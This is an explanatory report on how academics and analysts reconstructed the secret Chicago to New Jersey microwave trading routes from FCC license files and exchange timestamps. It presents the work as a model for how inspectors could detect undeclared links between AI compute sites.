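# How outside analysts mapped the private microwave networks of high-frequency traders, and what that means for finding undeclared links between AI sites

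## Why trading firms built radio links, and what a license record shows

High-frequency trading (HFT) is automated trading in which a lead of microseconds (millionths of a second) can decide who gets the trade. Starting in 2010, firms that trade this way, and companies that sell them connections, built private chains of radio dishes between the futures exchange near Chicago and the stock exchanges in New Jersey. They did not advertise the routes, and many applied for their radio licenses through little-known companies, but the licenses were public. Over the following decade, academics, a blogger and an engineer used license files, tower files, zoning papers and site visits to work out where many of the links in the United States and Europe ran, and in some cases which firm was behind them.

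The methods analysts used to map trading networks are also relevant to AI governance. One proposal for an international agreement is a per-site compute cap, which would limit the computing power of any one AI site, meaning a data center or campus that trains or runs large AI models. Training a large model is split across many processors that keep exchanging results, and these processors can be in different places if the links between them have enough capacity. Two sites that each respect the cap could therefore use a secret high-capacity link to train a model that neither could lawfully train alone. The cap works only if inspectors can find such undeclared links. The trading networks are a documented case of outsiders finding private long-distance links whose owners wanted no attention. The comparison is limited, however, because most of the discoveries about trading networks began with a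 spectrum license, and AI sites normally use optical fiber, which doesn't need one.

### Why Chicago prices move New Jersey prices

The most valuable information these links carry is the price of one futures contract, the E-mini S&P 500. It trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) and follows the S&P 500, an index of five hundred leading US stocks. For each point the index rises, the buyer gains $50 per contract from the seller, and for each point it falls, the buyer loses $50 to the seller. The CME's matching engine, the computer system that pairs buy and sell orders, is in a data center in Aurora, Illinois, on the outer edge of Chicago. The stocks in the index trade in suburban New Jersey. Nasdaq's data center is in Carteret, the New York Stock Exchange's is in Mahwah, and Equinix NY4, a large shared building in Secaucus, houses several more exchanges.

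News that affects US shares as a whole tends to show up in the E-mini first and in the shares a fraction of a second later. Traders described this pattern in a 2014 London Review of Books article, and financial economists have also documented it. The article suggests that the reason is probably leverage. A buyer of E-minis puts down a modest deposit and then gains or loses as if holding a large block of shares, so traders who expect to know something before others usually act on it in Aurora. Programs in New Jersey therefore watch the E-mini's order book, the running list of bids and offers. Even if the price hasn't changed, a pile-up of sell orders makes a fall in the shares over the next fraction of a second more likely than a rise.

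An astronomer, a physicist and a law professor worked out what one such move is worth. Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2012), in *Information Transmission between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*, took as their example SPY, a fund that tracks the same index and trades in New Jersey. Between April 2010 and August 2012 an E-mini contract stood at about $65,000 on average and moved in steps of $12.50, while a SPY share stood at about $130. The same proportional move in SPY is

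$$\frac{\$12.50}{\$65{,}000} \times \$130 = \$0.025$$

or 2.5 cents, at a time when the smallest gap between SPY's bid and offer was 1 cent. So when the E-mini ticks up, somebody in New Jersey is for a few milliseconds still offering SPY at a price that is about to look too low. A program that has heard about the tick can buy at the old price, and the market maker who posted the offer wants to cancel it before that happens. Both depend on news from Aurora. Upward ticks alone came about 10,000 times on a typical day. Laughlin and colleagues put the total profit at stake in this one fund, over the whole period, at around $0.5 billion. That is a rough figure, since it credits the full 2.5 cents to each of the 20 billion shares whose trading they trace to E-mini moves.

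The size of a firm's lead hardly matters in this race, because a firm that beats every rival by one microsecond gets the stale offer just as surely as one that beats them by a thousand. Bhattacherjee, Aqeel and colleagues (2020) estimate in *A Bird's Eye View of the World's Fastest Networks* that the two shortest licensed routes from Aurora to Secaucus differed by about 0.4 microseconds in April 2020, the time light takes to travel some 115 m. Real competition is more complicated than the SPY example. Laughlin and colleagues note that returns also depend on a firm's algorithm and on what its competitors run, so a slightly slower firm may still have a business.

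### Light in glass and radio in air

Latency is the time a signal takes from one end of a link to the other, here always one way. Trading data originally traveled almost entirely by optical fiber, in which light moves at roughly two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Air hardly slows radio waves at all: the loss is less than a tenth of 1 percent. The geodesic, or shortest path over the Earth's surface, from the CME's data center in Aurora to Equinix NY4 in Secaucus measures 1,186 km. With light at 299,792 km per second in a vacuum, the two latencies are:

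- radio in air: 1,186 ÷ 299,792 = 3.956 milliseconds
- light in fiber: 1,186 ÷ 199,861 = 5.934 milliseconds

(Bhattacherjee and colleagues give the minimum as 3.955 milliseconds, presumably from an unrounded distance.) The difference is 1.98 milliseconds, or 1,980 microseconds, while the leading radio networks are 0.4 microseconds apart. A firm that relies on fiber cannot be the fastest once a competitor has a decent radio link.

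The fiber figure is also optimistic, because it assumes a cable that runs exactly along the geodesic, and real cables take longer routes. In 2012, a signal on the fastest one, the purpose-built Spread Networks cable, took 6.55 milliseconds to travel from downtown Chicago to New Jersey, and Aurora is about 60 km further out.

Radio's main weakness is its low capacity. A single channel of the kind these networks license carries about 140 to 190 megabits per second, while a fiber route carries terabits, thousands of times more. One user told the London Review of Books author that "you have to pare down the data" before sending it. Reliability is a smaller problem. Rain weakens the signal and gales push dishes out of line, but people in the business said that a good microwave link works more than 99 percent of the time. Traders accept both limits because the message they most need to send, "the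 E-mini just went up", is tiny.

### The geometry of a hop

A microwave link is a chain of radio dishes on towers, each in line of sight of the next. Each tower-to-tower stretch is a hop, and at every tower a radio picks up the signal and sends it on. What mainly limits the length of a hop is the curve of the Earth. Laughlin and colleagues give the standard engineering condition, which applies at the midpoint of the hop, where the ground rises highest against the beam:

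$$h_{\text{tower}} > h_{\text{Fresnel}} + h_{\text{Earth}} + h_{\text{obstructions}}$$

$$h_{\text{Fresnel}} = 8.7\,\text{m} \times \sqrt{\frac{D}{f}} \qquad h_{\text{Earth}} = \frac{D^2}{50K}\,\text{m}$$

Here $D$ is the length of the hop in kilometers and $f$ the frequency in gigahertz.

The Fresnel height is needed because a radio beam fills a long, cigar-shaped volume around the line of sight, and an obstacle inside that volume weakens the signal even when the line itself is clear. Higher frequencies narrow this volume. The Earth term is the height of the bulge between the two towers due to the planet's curvature. $K$ corrects for bending by the atmosphere. Air normally thins with height, which bends the beam slightly downward, so it partly follows the curve of the ground. Engineers account for this by multiplying the Earth's radius by $K$, usually 4/3.

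Take a hop of 50 km at 6 GHz, with $K = 4/3$ and 10 m of trees and buildings in the way:

- Fresnel height: 8.7 × √(50/6) = 25.1 m
- Earth bulge: 50² ÷ (50 × 4/3) = 37.5 m
- obstructions: 10 m

The sum is 72.6 m, so the dishes at both ends must be about 73 m above the ground. This assumes flat ground; a tower on a hill can be shorter, but a hill in the middle of the path requires taller towers. If the air changes so that $K$ drops to 1, the bulge grows from 37.5 m to 50 m and takes up half of the Fresnel clearance, which is one reason a link can fade without a storm.

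Because the Earth term grows with the square of the distance, long hops quickly become impractical. At 100 km, the same sum comes to about 196 m. With 100 m towers, the formulas give a maximum hop of about 64 km. Laughlin and colleagues put the limit at roughly 70 km and conclude that a well-planned link between Chicago and New York needs 20 hops or more.

Every hop costs time as well as money. If $N$ is the number of hops, $L_{\text{rad}}$ the delay that each radio adds, $D_{\text{ex}}$ the extra distance compared with the geodesic and $c$ the speed of light, then the link's delay beyond the theoretical minimum is

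$$L_{\text{ex}} = N L_{\text{rad}} + \frac{D_{\text{ex}}}{c}$$

A radio link with 24 hops of about 50 km each would lose its entire 1,980-microsecond advantage over fiber if the radios added about 82 microseconds per hop. Nearly all the radios on the market in 2010 added many tens or even thousands of microseconds. Manufacturers then removed the error correction and buffering that caused most of the delay. By 2012 they were advertising radios that added less than 10 microseconds each, or less than 240 over 24 hops.

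The second term comes from bends in the route. If the heading changes by an angle $\alpha$ (in radians) between two equal hops, the detour adds about $\alpha^2/8$ of their combined length. A 10-degree bend between two 50 km hops adds about 380 m, or 1.3 microseconds. That is three times the gap between the two leading routes of 2020, which explains why firms would compete for one particular tower. A gradual drift adds relatively little length: a 1,200 km route can stray about 70 km from the geodesic and be only about 10 km longer. This geometry considerably narrows an outsider's search, because the towers of a competitive link must stand near a known line, a few tens of kilometers apart.

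### How a link gets its license

Dishes that use the same frequency in the same area can interfere with each other's signals, so governments license them. A spectrum license permits its holder to transmit on stated frequencies and, for these links, between stated places. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) grants these licenses. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Frequency coordination procedures* (2021), the FCC assigns frequencies so that each user can operate free of interference, and it gives each frequency in a service area to only one applicant unless a rule provides otherwise.

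Most of the work comes before the application, when the applicant must clear the proposed frequencies with existing users in the area and with anyone who has already applied. This step, called frequency coordination, produces its own notices. Laughlin and colleagues used these notices, along with license data and industry sources, to estimate that about 20 entities were building or running links between Chicago and New Jersey in 2012.

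The applicant then files electronically with the FCC. According to the January 2026 Code of Federal Regulations, it may start building at its own risk before the FCC decides. In the main bands that trading networks use, it may also start transmitting while the application is pending if coordination is complete, the towers pose no hazard to aircraft and a few other conditions hold. The FCC can also decide quickly. In 1996 Congress removed a rule that had made the agency wait 30 days after announcing an application for a private point-to-point station (Federal Register, 1996).

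A license lasts up to ten years, but it cancels automatically if the station is not in operation within 18 months of the grant. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Construction and coverage requirements* also requires the licensee to notify the FCC, no later than 15 days after the deadline, that it met the deadline. If only some of the licensed transmitters are running, the licensee must specify which ones in the notice. The FCC presumes that stations without such a notice were never built, and it publishes their names. The FCC's *Termination Pending Public Notice* (2026), dated April 1, listed twelve entire licenses in the microwave class that Bhattacherjee and colleagues searched for trading networks, and gave the holders 30 days to show that they had built on time.

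These deadlines make the license record better evidence than a permit alone. If a license is still in force after its second year, the licensee has normally stated that the station went into operation. The record is still weak evidence about any particular day. A link may have been on the air for weeks before the grant date, or may have stayed off the air for a year and a half after it, and no filing shows whether trading data ever crossed it.

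The rules have changed little recently. The FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025), an order that marked about 396 rule provisions for repeal, dropped the procedure for choosing between conflicting microwave applications. The FCC said the licensing system already avoids such conflicts. The order also cut some duplicate wording on construction but left the 18-month deadline unchanged. A September 2026 copy of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Fixed Microwave Services* still lists the sections on coordination, application contents, early operation and construction.

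### What the public record contains

Coordination only works if the next applicant can find out who is already transmitting, where, and in which direction. This is the practical reason for an open register, and it leaves a secretive licensee with little choice, because the data that protects its link from interference also reveals where the link is. Anyone can search the FCC's database, the Universal Licensing System, by licensee name or call sign (the identifier of each license), and download the data in bulk. The FCC also announces applications as they arrive. In one notice, the FCC (2026) listed each applicant's name with coordinates, frequency and date of receipt.

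The main fields for a fixed microwave link are these:

| Field | What it contains | Use to an outside analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | Latitude and longitude of the transmitting and receiving sites, to within one arc second (about 30 m), and ground elevation to within 1 m | Puts both ends of a hop on the map |
| Antennas | Model, gain and height above ground | Shows whether the path clears the terrain |
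| Path | Compass direction and length | Gives a check on the coordinates |
| Signal | Frequencies, polarization, power and modulation | Gives a ceiling on how much data the hop can carry |
| Dates | Grant, expiry and any cancellation | Allows a map of the network on a chosen past date |
| Licensee and contact | Company name, address and a contact | Offers a first clue to the owner |

The last row is the least reliable, because the licensee named there may be a front for the firm that uses the link. Laughlin and colleagues found that the names on the Chicago to New Jersey licenses generally belonged to companies set up to hide who used the route. Identifying the real owner or user (attribution) usually takes evidence from outside the database. The technical fields are much harder to fake, because a false position or frequency would defeat the coordination that protects the licensee's own signal.

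A license record also has no field for the route as a whole. A license typically covers one transmitting site and the site or sites that receive from it, and it doesn't have to mention Aurora, Secaucus or trading. Radyn's *Microwave License Search*, a private search tool for FCC data, listed 311,711 call signs and 631,435 point-to-point paths on November 12, 2026. A 24-hop link takes up a few dozen of those entries, possibly under more than one company name, and an outsider has to find them and join them end to end to map the link.

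## Fifteen Chicago to New Jersey routes found in license files in 2012

Laughlin and colleagues did this for the whole Chicago to New Jersey corridor in 2012. They wrote software to parse the FCC's database and rebuilt fifteen complete routes. By September 1, 2012, the FCC had granted all the licenses for some of these routes, and the companies behind the others had at least filed a complete set of applications. They circulated a draft of their paper that November, and the *Financial Review* published the final version in 2014 with the same table of routes.

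### From the first filing to fifteen routes

A company named AB Services filed the earliest application on September 22, 2010, about a month after Spread Networks opened its cable. Its route eventually had 18 hops. Laughlin and colleagues write that the first "clandestine" microwave route became fully licensed that fall. They don't name it, but it was probably AB Services' route, because the next company, Auburn Data Systems, didn't file until December 11. Thought Transmissions followed on December 23, and twelve more companies filed their first applications between June 2011 and March 2012.

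The paper says little about how the software works, but anyone can repeat the basic step by hand. Two licenses with a tower in common may be neighboring pieces of one route. Take four files of Jefferson Microwave, whose route was the fastest of the fifteen. Radyn's *Overview for Microwave License WQOV560* lists three sites in northern Ohio: Wauseon, Perrysburg and one labeled Medusa. Medusa appears again in WQOV324, with Lorain and Chagrin Falls. Chagrin Falls leads to WQOV563, which adds Sharpsville and Foxburg in Pennsylvania, and WQOV564 continues from Foxburg to Reynoldsville. Four files give eight towers and seven hops in a row. (These entries date from a renewal in December 2021, so the 2012 towers may have differed.)

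If a route branches, an analyst has to decide which way the main route goes. WQOV563, for example, also lists the sites Hiram and Utica. When a route had several paths or ended at several data centers, Laughlin and colleagues assumed the shortest path if they could.

Software is necessary because there are so many files. In the two years before September 2012, companies across the United States filed 187,338 applications for microwave sites, covering about 94,000 paths. At least 1,422 of those paths appeared to belong to trading networks between Chicago and New Jersey. Their combined length was 51,606 km, about 4 percent of the national total. These figures count each direction and each frequency of a hop separately, so they are much larger than the number of hops.

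### How to read the table

The table below has the fifteen routes in order of estimated speed, fastest first. The names are those of the licensees of record.

| Licensee | First file | Hops | Geodesic (km) | Path (km) | Detour delay (µs) | Radio delay (µs) | Excess latency (µs) | Capacity (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferson Microwave | Aug 17, 2011 | 20 | 1,187 | 1,195 | 30 | 200 | 230 | 330 |
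| Zen Networks | Nov 22, 2011 | 31 | 1,179 | 1,188 | 30 | 310 | 340 | 382 |
| Webline Holdings | Sep 29, 2011 | 32 | 1,186 | 1,200 | 47 | 320 | 367 | 191 |
| High Voltage Commun. | Feb 28, 2012 | 25 | 1,179 | 1,232 | 177 | 250 | 427 | 334 |
| World Class Wireless | Oct 7, 2011 | 30 | 1,184 | 1,241 | 200 | 300 | 500 | 167 |
| Coralinks | Nov 15, 2011 | 33 | 1,180 | 1,236 | 188 | 330 | 518 | 139 |
| Auburn Data Systems | Dec 11, 2010 | 40 | 1,186 | 1,224 | 127 | 400 | 527 | 164 |
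| Appalachian Broadcasting | Jun 28, 2011 | 26 | 1,128 | 1,211 | 277 | 260 | 537 | 382 |
| MVC Research | Mar 23, 2012 | 36 | 1,165 | 1,224 | 197 | 360 | 557 | 167 |
| TRF Services | Mar 7, 2012 | 31 | 1,179 | 1,255 | 253 | 310 | 563 | 167 |
| AB Services | Sep 22, 2010 | 18 | 1,140 | 1,269 | 430 | 180 | 610 | 310 |
| Newgig Networks | Oct 5, 2011 | 37 | 1,135 | 1,210 | 250 | 370 | 620 | 278 |
| Velox Networks | Mar 30, 2012 | 37 | 1,155 | 1,247 | 306 | 370 | 677 | 139 |
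| Thought Transmissions | Dec 23, 2010 | 81 | 1,104 | 1,226 | 406 | 810 | 1,216 | 135 |
| SW Networks | Aug 2, 2011 | 77 | 1,190 | 1,340 | 500 | 770 | 1,270 | 139 |

"First file" is the date of the earliest application, which may be long before the link carried any data. The geodesic is the straight-line distance between the two ends of the radio route, which are not always at the exchanges. The path is the total length of the hops. The detour delay is the difference between path and geodesic, divided by the speed of light. The radio delay is the number of hops times an assumed 10 µs. The excess latency is the sum of the two delays, or the time lost compared with a straight link with instantaneous radios. Capacity is the highest licensed data rate, summed over all channels. The original table also lists the number of files per route, from 38 for MVC Research to 386 for World Class Wireless,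 whose total includes applications for other routes.

Appalachian Broadcasting's two delays are swapped in the original table. Its 26 radios add 260 µs, at 10 µs each, and its 83 km detour adds 277 µs. Correcting the swap changes the total only from 539 to 537 µs.

For Jefferson Microwave, the calculation goes like this:

- detour: 9 km ÷ 299,792 km per second = 30 µs
- radios: 20 × 10 µs = 200 µs
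- excess latency: 30 + 200 = 230 µs
- total one-way latency: 1,187 ÷ 299,792 = 3.959 ms, plus 0.230 ms = 4.19 ms

The rounded distances differ by 8 km, but the paper gives 9 km, presumably from unrounded figures. The main text of the 2014 version instead assumes 7 µs per radio, which brings the total down to 4.13 ms. This latency has to be assumed because FCC records name the radio model, but the latency of these models is generally confidential.

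Thought Transmissions' route had 81 hops averaging 15 km, against 60 km for Jefferson, and its path was 122 km longer than the geodesic. Even with radios that added no delay, the detour would have added 406 µs, well above Jefferson's 230 µs with ordinary radios. Its geodesic is also about 80 km shorter than Jefferson's, so the route probably didn't reach all the way from Aurora to the New Jersey exchanges. It may have ended in downtown Chicago, where the CME housed traders' computers until January 2012. The table leaves out whatever connection covered the rest of the way, and the paper warns against directly comparing routes with different endpoints.

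The order in the middle of the table depends heavily on the assumption that each radio adds 10 µs. AB Services had 22 fewer hops than Auburn Data Systems but lost 303 µs more to its detour, so Auburn is ahead at 10 µs per radio, but AB Services would be ahead at more than about 14 µs. The authors also ignore the cables between the radios at each tower, which they estimate add 0.75 µs per tower, or 15 to 60 µs per route. This omission doesn't matter much when 110 µs separates first and second place, but it would matter a lot for the 2020 rankings, in which the leaders are fractions of a microsecond apart.

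### Why some routes were five times worse than others

The excess latency of the slowest route is more than five times that of the fastest, although radio waves travel at the same speed on every route and the companies could in principle rent the same towers and buy the same radios. Some companies used far more hops than the terrain required. Six of the fifteen routes had more hops than AT&T's telephone relay between New York and Chicago, which opened in 1949 with 34.

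Laughlin and colleagues blame the usual way of planning a microwave route, which is one hop at a time. From each tower, the planner picks the usable next tower that lies closest to the right direction. If a tower has $n$ usable neighbors scattered around it, the best of them will typically be off by about $\pi/n$ radians. Over a whole route these errors add up to an excess distance of roughly

$$D_{\text{ex}} \approx \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{\pi}{n}\right)^2 D_{\text{tot}}$$

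where $D_{\text{tot}}$ is the length of the path. For a 1,200 km path, ten neighbors per tower give about 30 km of excess distance, and five give about 118 km. Nine of the fifteen routes fall within this range. Three are somewhat worse, and only Webline, Jefferson and Zen are clearly better. The density of towers in the FCC's data also suggests five to ten usable neighbors, so the formula is probably about right for most of the corridor.

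Planning several hops together produces a much shorter route than choosing them one at a time. If the planner considers the two best towers at each step instead of only one, the average candidate is about 50 percent further off the right heading, but two successive hops can be combined in four ways, and one of the four may be nearly straight. Bends between hops add distance, so a pair that lines up is worth more than a single hop in exactly the right direction. With 20 hops there are over a million combinations, which a computer can search for the shortest complete route.

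The paper applies this to the real towers in the corridor. If a company could use the top of every tower, the best route would be only about 0.2 km longer than the geodesic, but other tenants occupy many of the best positions. Tower companies were therefore asked about a sample of towers, and the paper uses their answers to model which towers and heights would be free. Under this model, the search routinely produced routes with 19 to 24 hops that were 4 to 10 km longer than the geodesic. The paper maps 7,700 of these example routes, all shorter than any licensed route.

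I think this is good evidence that planning was the main problem, with one reservation about frequencies.

The model covers tower space and clearance over terrain but not interference with existing users. According to the paper, crowded spectrum did not hinder the early networks but was likely to become a key constraint for later ones.

### Scale and cost

The fifteen routes had 554 hops on about 490 towers, out of some 19,000 in the band of latitude between Chicago and New Jersey. If they had shared no towers, they would have needed 569, so dozens of towers must have served more than one route. The routes had a combined capacity of about 3.4 gigabits per second, a tiny fraction of what one fiber route carries. Demand was still high enough that, by the paper's estimate, at least thirteen radio manufacturers developed special equipment for low-latency links within two years.

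The cost estimates are simple multiplications. A finished hop, including equipment, surveys, licensing and tower work, cost $100,000 to $250,000, and the authors expected trading networks to be near the top of that range:

- construction: 554 hops × $250,000 = about $139 million
- tower rent: 554 hops × 16 feet of antenna × $100 per foot per month = about $10 million a year
- power, maintenance and other running costs: about as much again

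Over five years this comes to roughly $250 million. The rent figure rests on one consultant's rule of thumb, and the construction figure leaves out unfinished networks and any missing from the FCC's database. The November 2012 draft also gave a total of more than $500 million, which apparently included about $300 million for the Spread Networks cable. Laughlin and colleagues dropped that total from the abstract in the final version but kept the estimates behind it.

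Cost depends mainly on the number of hops, so good planning saved money as well as time. At $250,000 per hop, Jefferson's route would have cost about $5 million and Thought Transmissions' about $20 million. The exception is AB Services, whose 18 hops made its route the cheapest, at $4.5 million, but whose 129 km detour left it eleventh in speed. The paper predicted that a new network could match or beat the best existing ones for $5 million to $8 million.

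### Companies that hid the user, and one route under three names

Most of the licensees in the table were such front companies, although a few were carriers that publicly offered their services. Laughlin and colleagues name the firm behind only one of the fifteen routes. They traced Jefferson Microwave to McKay Brothers, which sells fast connections to traders. Jefferson's renewed licenses later showed this link openly, since they listed a McKay Brothers e-mail address as the contact.

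Three companies held the licenses for the route listed under Thought Transmissions: Thought Transmissions, Fundamental Broadcasting and Comprehensive Wireless. A search for any one of these names would return disconnected hops.

The license files nevertheless contain several signs that the three belong together. Radyn's *Overview for Microwave License WQRE939*, for Thought Transmissions, gives the same telephone number and named person as the licenses of Fundamental Broadcasting (WQRE945) and Comprehensive Wireless (WQRE930). All three also give an address at 1209 Orange Street in Wilmington, Delaware, but this is weak evidence because a registered agent there provides a legal address for hundreds of thousands of companies. The telephone number may be the agent's too. The named person is better evidence, and so are the companies' FCC registration numbers (0020320149, 0020320180 and 0020320198),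 which lie within 50 of each other and suggest that someone registered the three at about the same time.

Shared towers give the clearest connection between the companies. License WQTV806 allows Thought Transmissions to transmit from a tower labeled ASR1054328 to one labeled CCI839469. WQTX880, which the FCC granted in May 2014, allows Fundamental Broadcasting to transmit over the same hop in the opposite direction, though the two companies had declared no relationship. Elsewhere, a Thought Transmissions license from April 2013, WQRB442, reaches a tower labeled ATC303873, where a Fundamental Broadcasting license, WQQR679, begins. At least two of these licenses are later than the 2012 reconstruction, but they show why splitting a route among companies gives little protection. The split defeats a search by company name, but an analyst can still find the next hop by searching for licenses at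 the same tower.

### Licensed links and working links

Laughlin and colleagues note that a license doesn't prove a link is working. They thought a number of the fifteen routes were "almost certainly still under construction" in September 2012. They also note that one can't tell from license data how many firms use a route.

It is hard to say how many were running by then. The paper estimates that a company in a hurry could build a route within 6 to 12 months of starting the licensing process. Counting from the first filing dates in the table, six of the fifteen routes could have been operating by September 1, 2012 if each took 12 months, and twelve if each took 6. The paper's estimate was up to half a dozen by the spring or summer of that year. The FCC's construction deadline was little help at this point because licensees have 18 months to build. Twelve of the routes had their first application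 on or after June 28, 2011, so the deadline could not have passed for any of their licenses.

Jefferson Microwave's route has confirmation from outside the license files. The trade publication A-Team Insight reports that McKay Brothers' first microwave network went live in July 2012, eleven months after Jefferson's first application, and that customers traded over it. The route probably ended at Equinix NY4 in Secaucus, as A-Team Insight reports. Laughlin and colleagues place its eastern end at Nasdaq's data center in Carteret, 1,187 km from Aurora, but elsewhere in the same paper they give the distance between Aurora and Carteret as 1,179 km. Equinix NY4 is 1,186 km from Aurora.

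The reconstruction was also incomplete. Three more companies, China Cat Productions, Pitt Power and Converge Towers, held only some of the licenses for a route, and other networks were at an earlier stage or ran through Washington, DC. The paper's estimate of about 20 entities building or running links suggests that the fifteen routes were most of the total, but that estimate draws partly on the same FCC data, so both counts would miss a network that never appeared in the database. The paper used the exchanges' trading records to measure the effect of links that were in use.

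## What trading data showed about links in use

When a faster link out of Aurora comes into use, share prices in New Jersey start to react sooner to the E-mini, even if nobody knows where the link runs. Laughlin and colleagues looked for this effect on 558 trading days between April 27, 2010 and August 17, 2012. The trading data gave them a check on the license map that did not depend on the FCC.

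### How to measure the delay

The measurement needs precise records from both ends. The CME stamps every E-mini trade and order to the millisecond, and Nasdaq stamps its messages in Carteret to the nanosecond. Both exchanges set their clocks by GPS satellites, so an analyst can compare the two sets of timestamps directly. For one trading day, the procedure goes like this:

1. Go through the day millisecond by millisecond, from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m., and mark each millisecond in which the last traded price of the E-mini changed.
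2. For each marked millisecond, look at the 30 milliseconds before it and the 30 after it. In each of these, count the SPY shares that traders at Nasdaq added to the bids and the shares that they removed from the offers, at the last traded price and one cent to either side.
3. If the E-mini fell, reverse the sign, so that rises and falls add up instead of canceling.
4. Add up the counts for each lag and divide by the number of marked milliseconds. The result is a curve of the average reaction from 30 ms before a price change to 30 ms after it.
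5. Read off the lag at which the curve rises above the noise.

SPY orders constantly come and go for reasons unrelated to Aurora, so the reaction must be averaged over thousands of price changes for this other activity to cancel out. On February 15, 2012, a fairly typical day, the average reaction in the seventh millisecond was about 800 shares. If the E-mini had risen, that could mean about 400 shares taken off the offers and 400 added to the bids. A fund that moves against the index reacted in the opposite direction, and funds that hold gold or government bonds hardly reacted, as expected if the curve measures news about US shares.

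Laughlin and colleagues also computed the curve from SPY trades instead of orders. On the same day it peaked at 7.2 ± 1.1 ms, although several microwave routes were probably running by then. The peak reflects what most of the market was doing, and most traders were probably still on fiber. The fastest link shows up at the front edge of the curve, so they track the lag by which 5 percent of the total reaction has occurred and the lag at which the reaction first becomes statistically significant.

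### The fall from 2010 to 2012

In the first months of the data, no significant reaction appeared before 7 ms. By the end, the response time had fallen by about 3 ms. The table compares the first reactions with the latency of the fastest connection known at the time. The last row uses an estimate.

| Period | Fastest connection | One-way latency (ms) | First reactions in New Jersey (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
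| April to August 2010 | Older fiber routes | 7.25–7.95 | 7–8 |
| Fall 2010 | Spread Networks fiber | 6.65 | 6–7 |
| August 2012 | Best microwave route | about 4.1–4.2 (estimated from licenses) | 3–4 |

The first drop, of roughly 1 to 1.5 ms, came around the time Spread Networks opened its cable in August 2010. Fiber needs no spectrum license, so even a perfect search of the FCC's database would have missed the cable. But an outsider with only trading data could have noticed in the fall of 2010 that somebody had a faster connection.

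But that outsider could not have told what the connection was. Laughlin and colleagues could attribute the drop to the cable because Spread Networks had announced it and quoted a latency. Even then, the drop only roughly matches the expected change. Based on the quoted latencies, the cable should have saved between 0.6 and 1.3 ms, but at about the same time the CME moved its matching engine from downtown Chicago to Aurora, which should have added a fraction of a millisecond. Timestamps at one end were in whole milliseconds, so a closer match was probably too much to expect.

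From about March 2011 the delay fell by roughly another 2 ms. The decline was mostly gradual, which fits a period when firms were building or renting microwave links one after another. The delay dropped more sharply in early July 2012, and the paper suggests that a network with several users may have opened then. McKay Brothers' network, which went live that month, is an obvious candidate, though the paper doesn't name it.

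In April 2013, CME and Nasdaq launched their own radio connection between Aurora and Carteret (Flanagan 2013, *CME and Nasdaq Launch Microwave Link*). They advertised a one-way time of under 4.25 ms, against 6.65 ms on the fastest fiber. The advertised radio time is close to the 4.1 to 4.2 ms that Laughlin and colleagues had estimated for the best licensed route.

### Reactions faster than light

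Light needs 3.93 ms to travel from Aurora to Carteret, so no link can carry news of an E-mini trade in less time. Yet from late 2011 on, the curves show a statistically significant reaction at shorter lags, and it grew during 2012.

Prediction may explain responses that appear faster than light. In the 10 ms before an E-mini price change, the CME's order book already shifts by about 10 contracts on average. Suppose the shift happens 2 ms before the trade and a link carries the news to New Jersey in 4.2 ms. A program there can then react to the shift 2.2 ms after the trade, too soon for a response to the trade itself. Alternatively, a firm may send orders to both exchanges on a schedule set by GPS, so no news has to travel between them.

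This complicates the measurement, because a better prediction program moves the front edge of the curve just as a faster link does. The table probably shows this problem, since the latencies in the third column fall by about 3 ms but the first reactions fall by about 4 ms. Laughlin and colleagues concluded that links and predictions were probably both improving and that their effects were hard to separate. The best argument that links account for much of the fall is that the whole trade curve moved earlier while keeping roughly the same shape. If only a few firms had learned to predict, we would expect only the front edge to move.

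Clock errors could also mislead. A constant error would distort the measured delay but not its fall over time, whereas a correction to one exchange's clock partway through the sample could look like a new link. The authors could not inspect the clocks, so they checked them indirectly. On September 18, 2013, the Federal Reserve lifted the embargo on a policy announcement at 2:00 p.m., and some traders already knew its content. At Nasdaq, $4.9 million of SPY changed hands 0.39 ms after the hour, and at the CME a large number of E-minis traded with the first timestamp after it. The two clocks must therefore have agreed to within about a millisecond that day. But that day came thirteen months after the sample ended, so it is only weak evidence about the clocks in 2010.

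Changes at an exchange can also shorten the delay without any new link. Until January 29, 2012, traders' computers were in downtown Chicago, so a firm whose microwave link started in Aurora may have had to send prices downtown and back first, adding up to about 0.5 ms. The CME then opened Aurora to traders' computers, and the measured delay dropped at about that time.

### A second measurement from timestamps alone

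Dobrev and Schaumburg (2023), in *High-Frequency Cross-Market Trading*, reached a similar result with a simpler method that ignores prices altogether. They call a millisecond active if a trade takes place in it. For each offset $t$, they count how often an active millisecond in one market lines up with an active millisecond in the other market $t$ milliseconds later:

$$X_t = \frac{\text{matches at offset } t}{\text{active milliseconds in the less active market}} - \text{chance level}$$

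The chance level is the average of the same ratio at offsets between 500 and 1,000 ms, where any match should be a coincidence. In the paper's worked example, one market has six active milliseconds and the other has nine. Two of them match at an offset of 0 ms and five at 1 ms, so the ratio rises from 1/3 to 5/6, and the likely delay is one millisecond.

For the E-mini and SPY in 2014, the measure peaks sharply at 5 ms, with the E-mini leading. That delay is too short for any cable known at the time, including Spread Networks'. (Dobrev and Schaumburg put the speed-of-light minimum at about 4.7 ms, but the correct figure for Aurora to Secaucus is 3.96 ms.) The typical delay had fallen since 2010 and leveled off in 2013, continuing the trend that Laughlin and colleagues found. The method still relies on the exchanges' clocks, so doubts about those clocks remain.

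Their results for US government bonds show how an exchange upgrade can mislead. BrokerTec, a bond trading platform in Secaucus, replaced its system in March 2012 and cut its average processing time from about 10 ms to less than 0.2 ms. The measured delay between bonds and bond futures also fell. Someone who didn't know about the upgrade could easily have credited the whole drop to a new link.

### Why the data could not identify a firm or a route

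Public trading records are anonymous and combine the reactions of every firm in the market. Laughlin and colleagues note that data on who sent each order would have helped to separate these reactions. Regulators have such data. After a sharp swing in US government bond prices on October 15, 2014, official investigators compared the ten largest bank dealers with the ten largest principal trading firms, which trade with their own money and often at high speed. Dobrev and Schaumburg report that only the trading firms showed the 5 ms pattern. An investigator who knows who sent each order can therefore tell at least what kind of firm uses fast links, and could presumably run the same test on a single firm.

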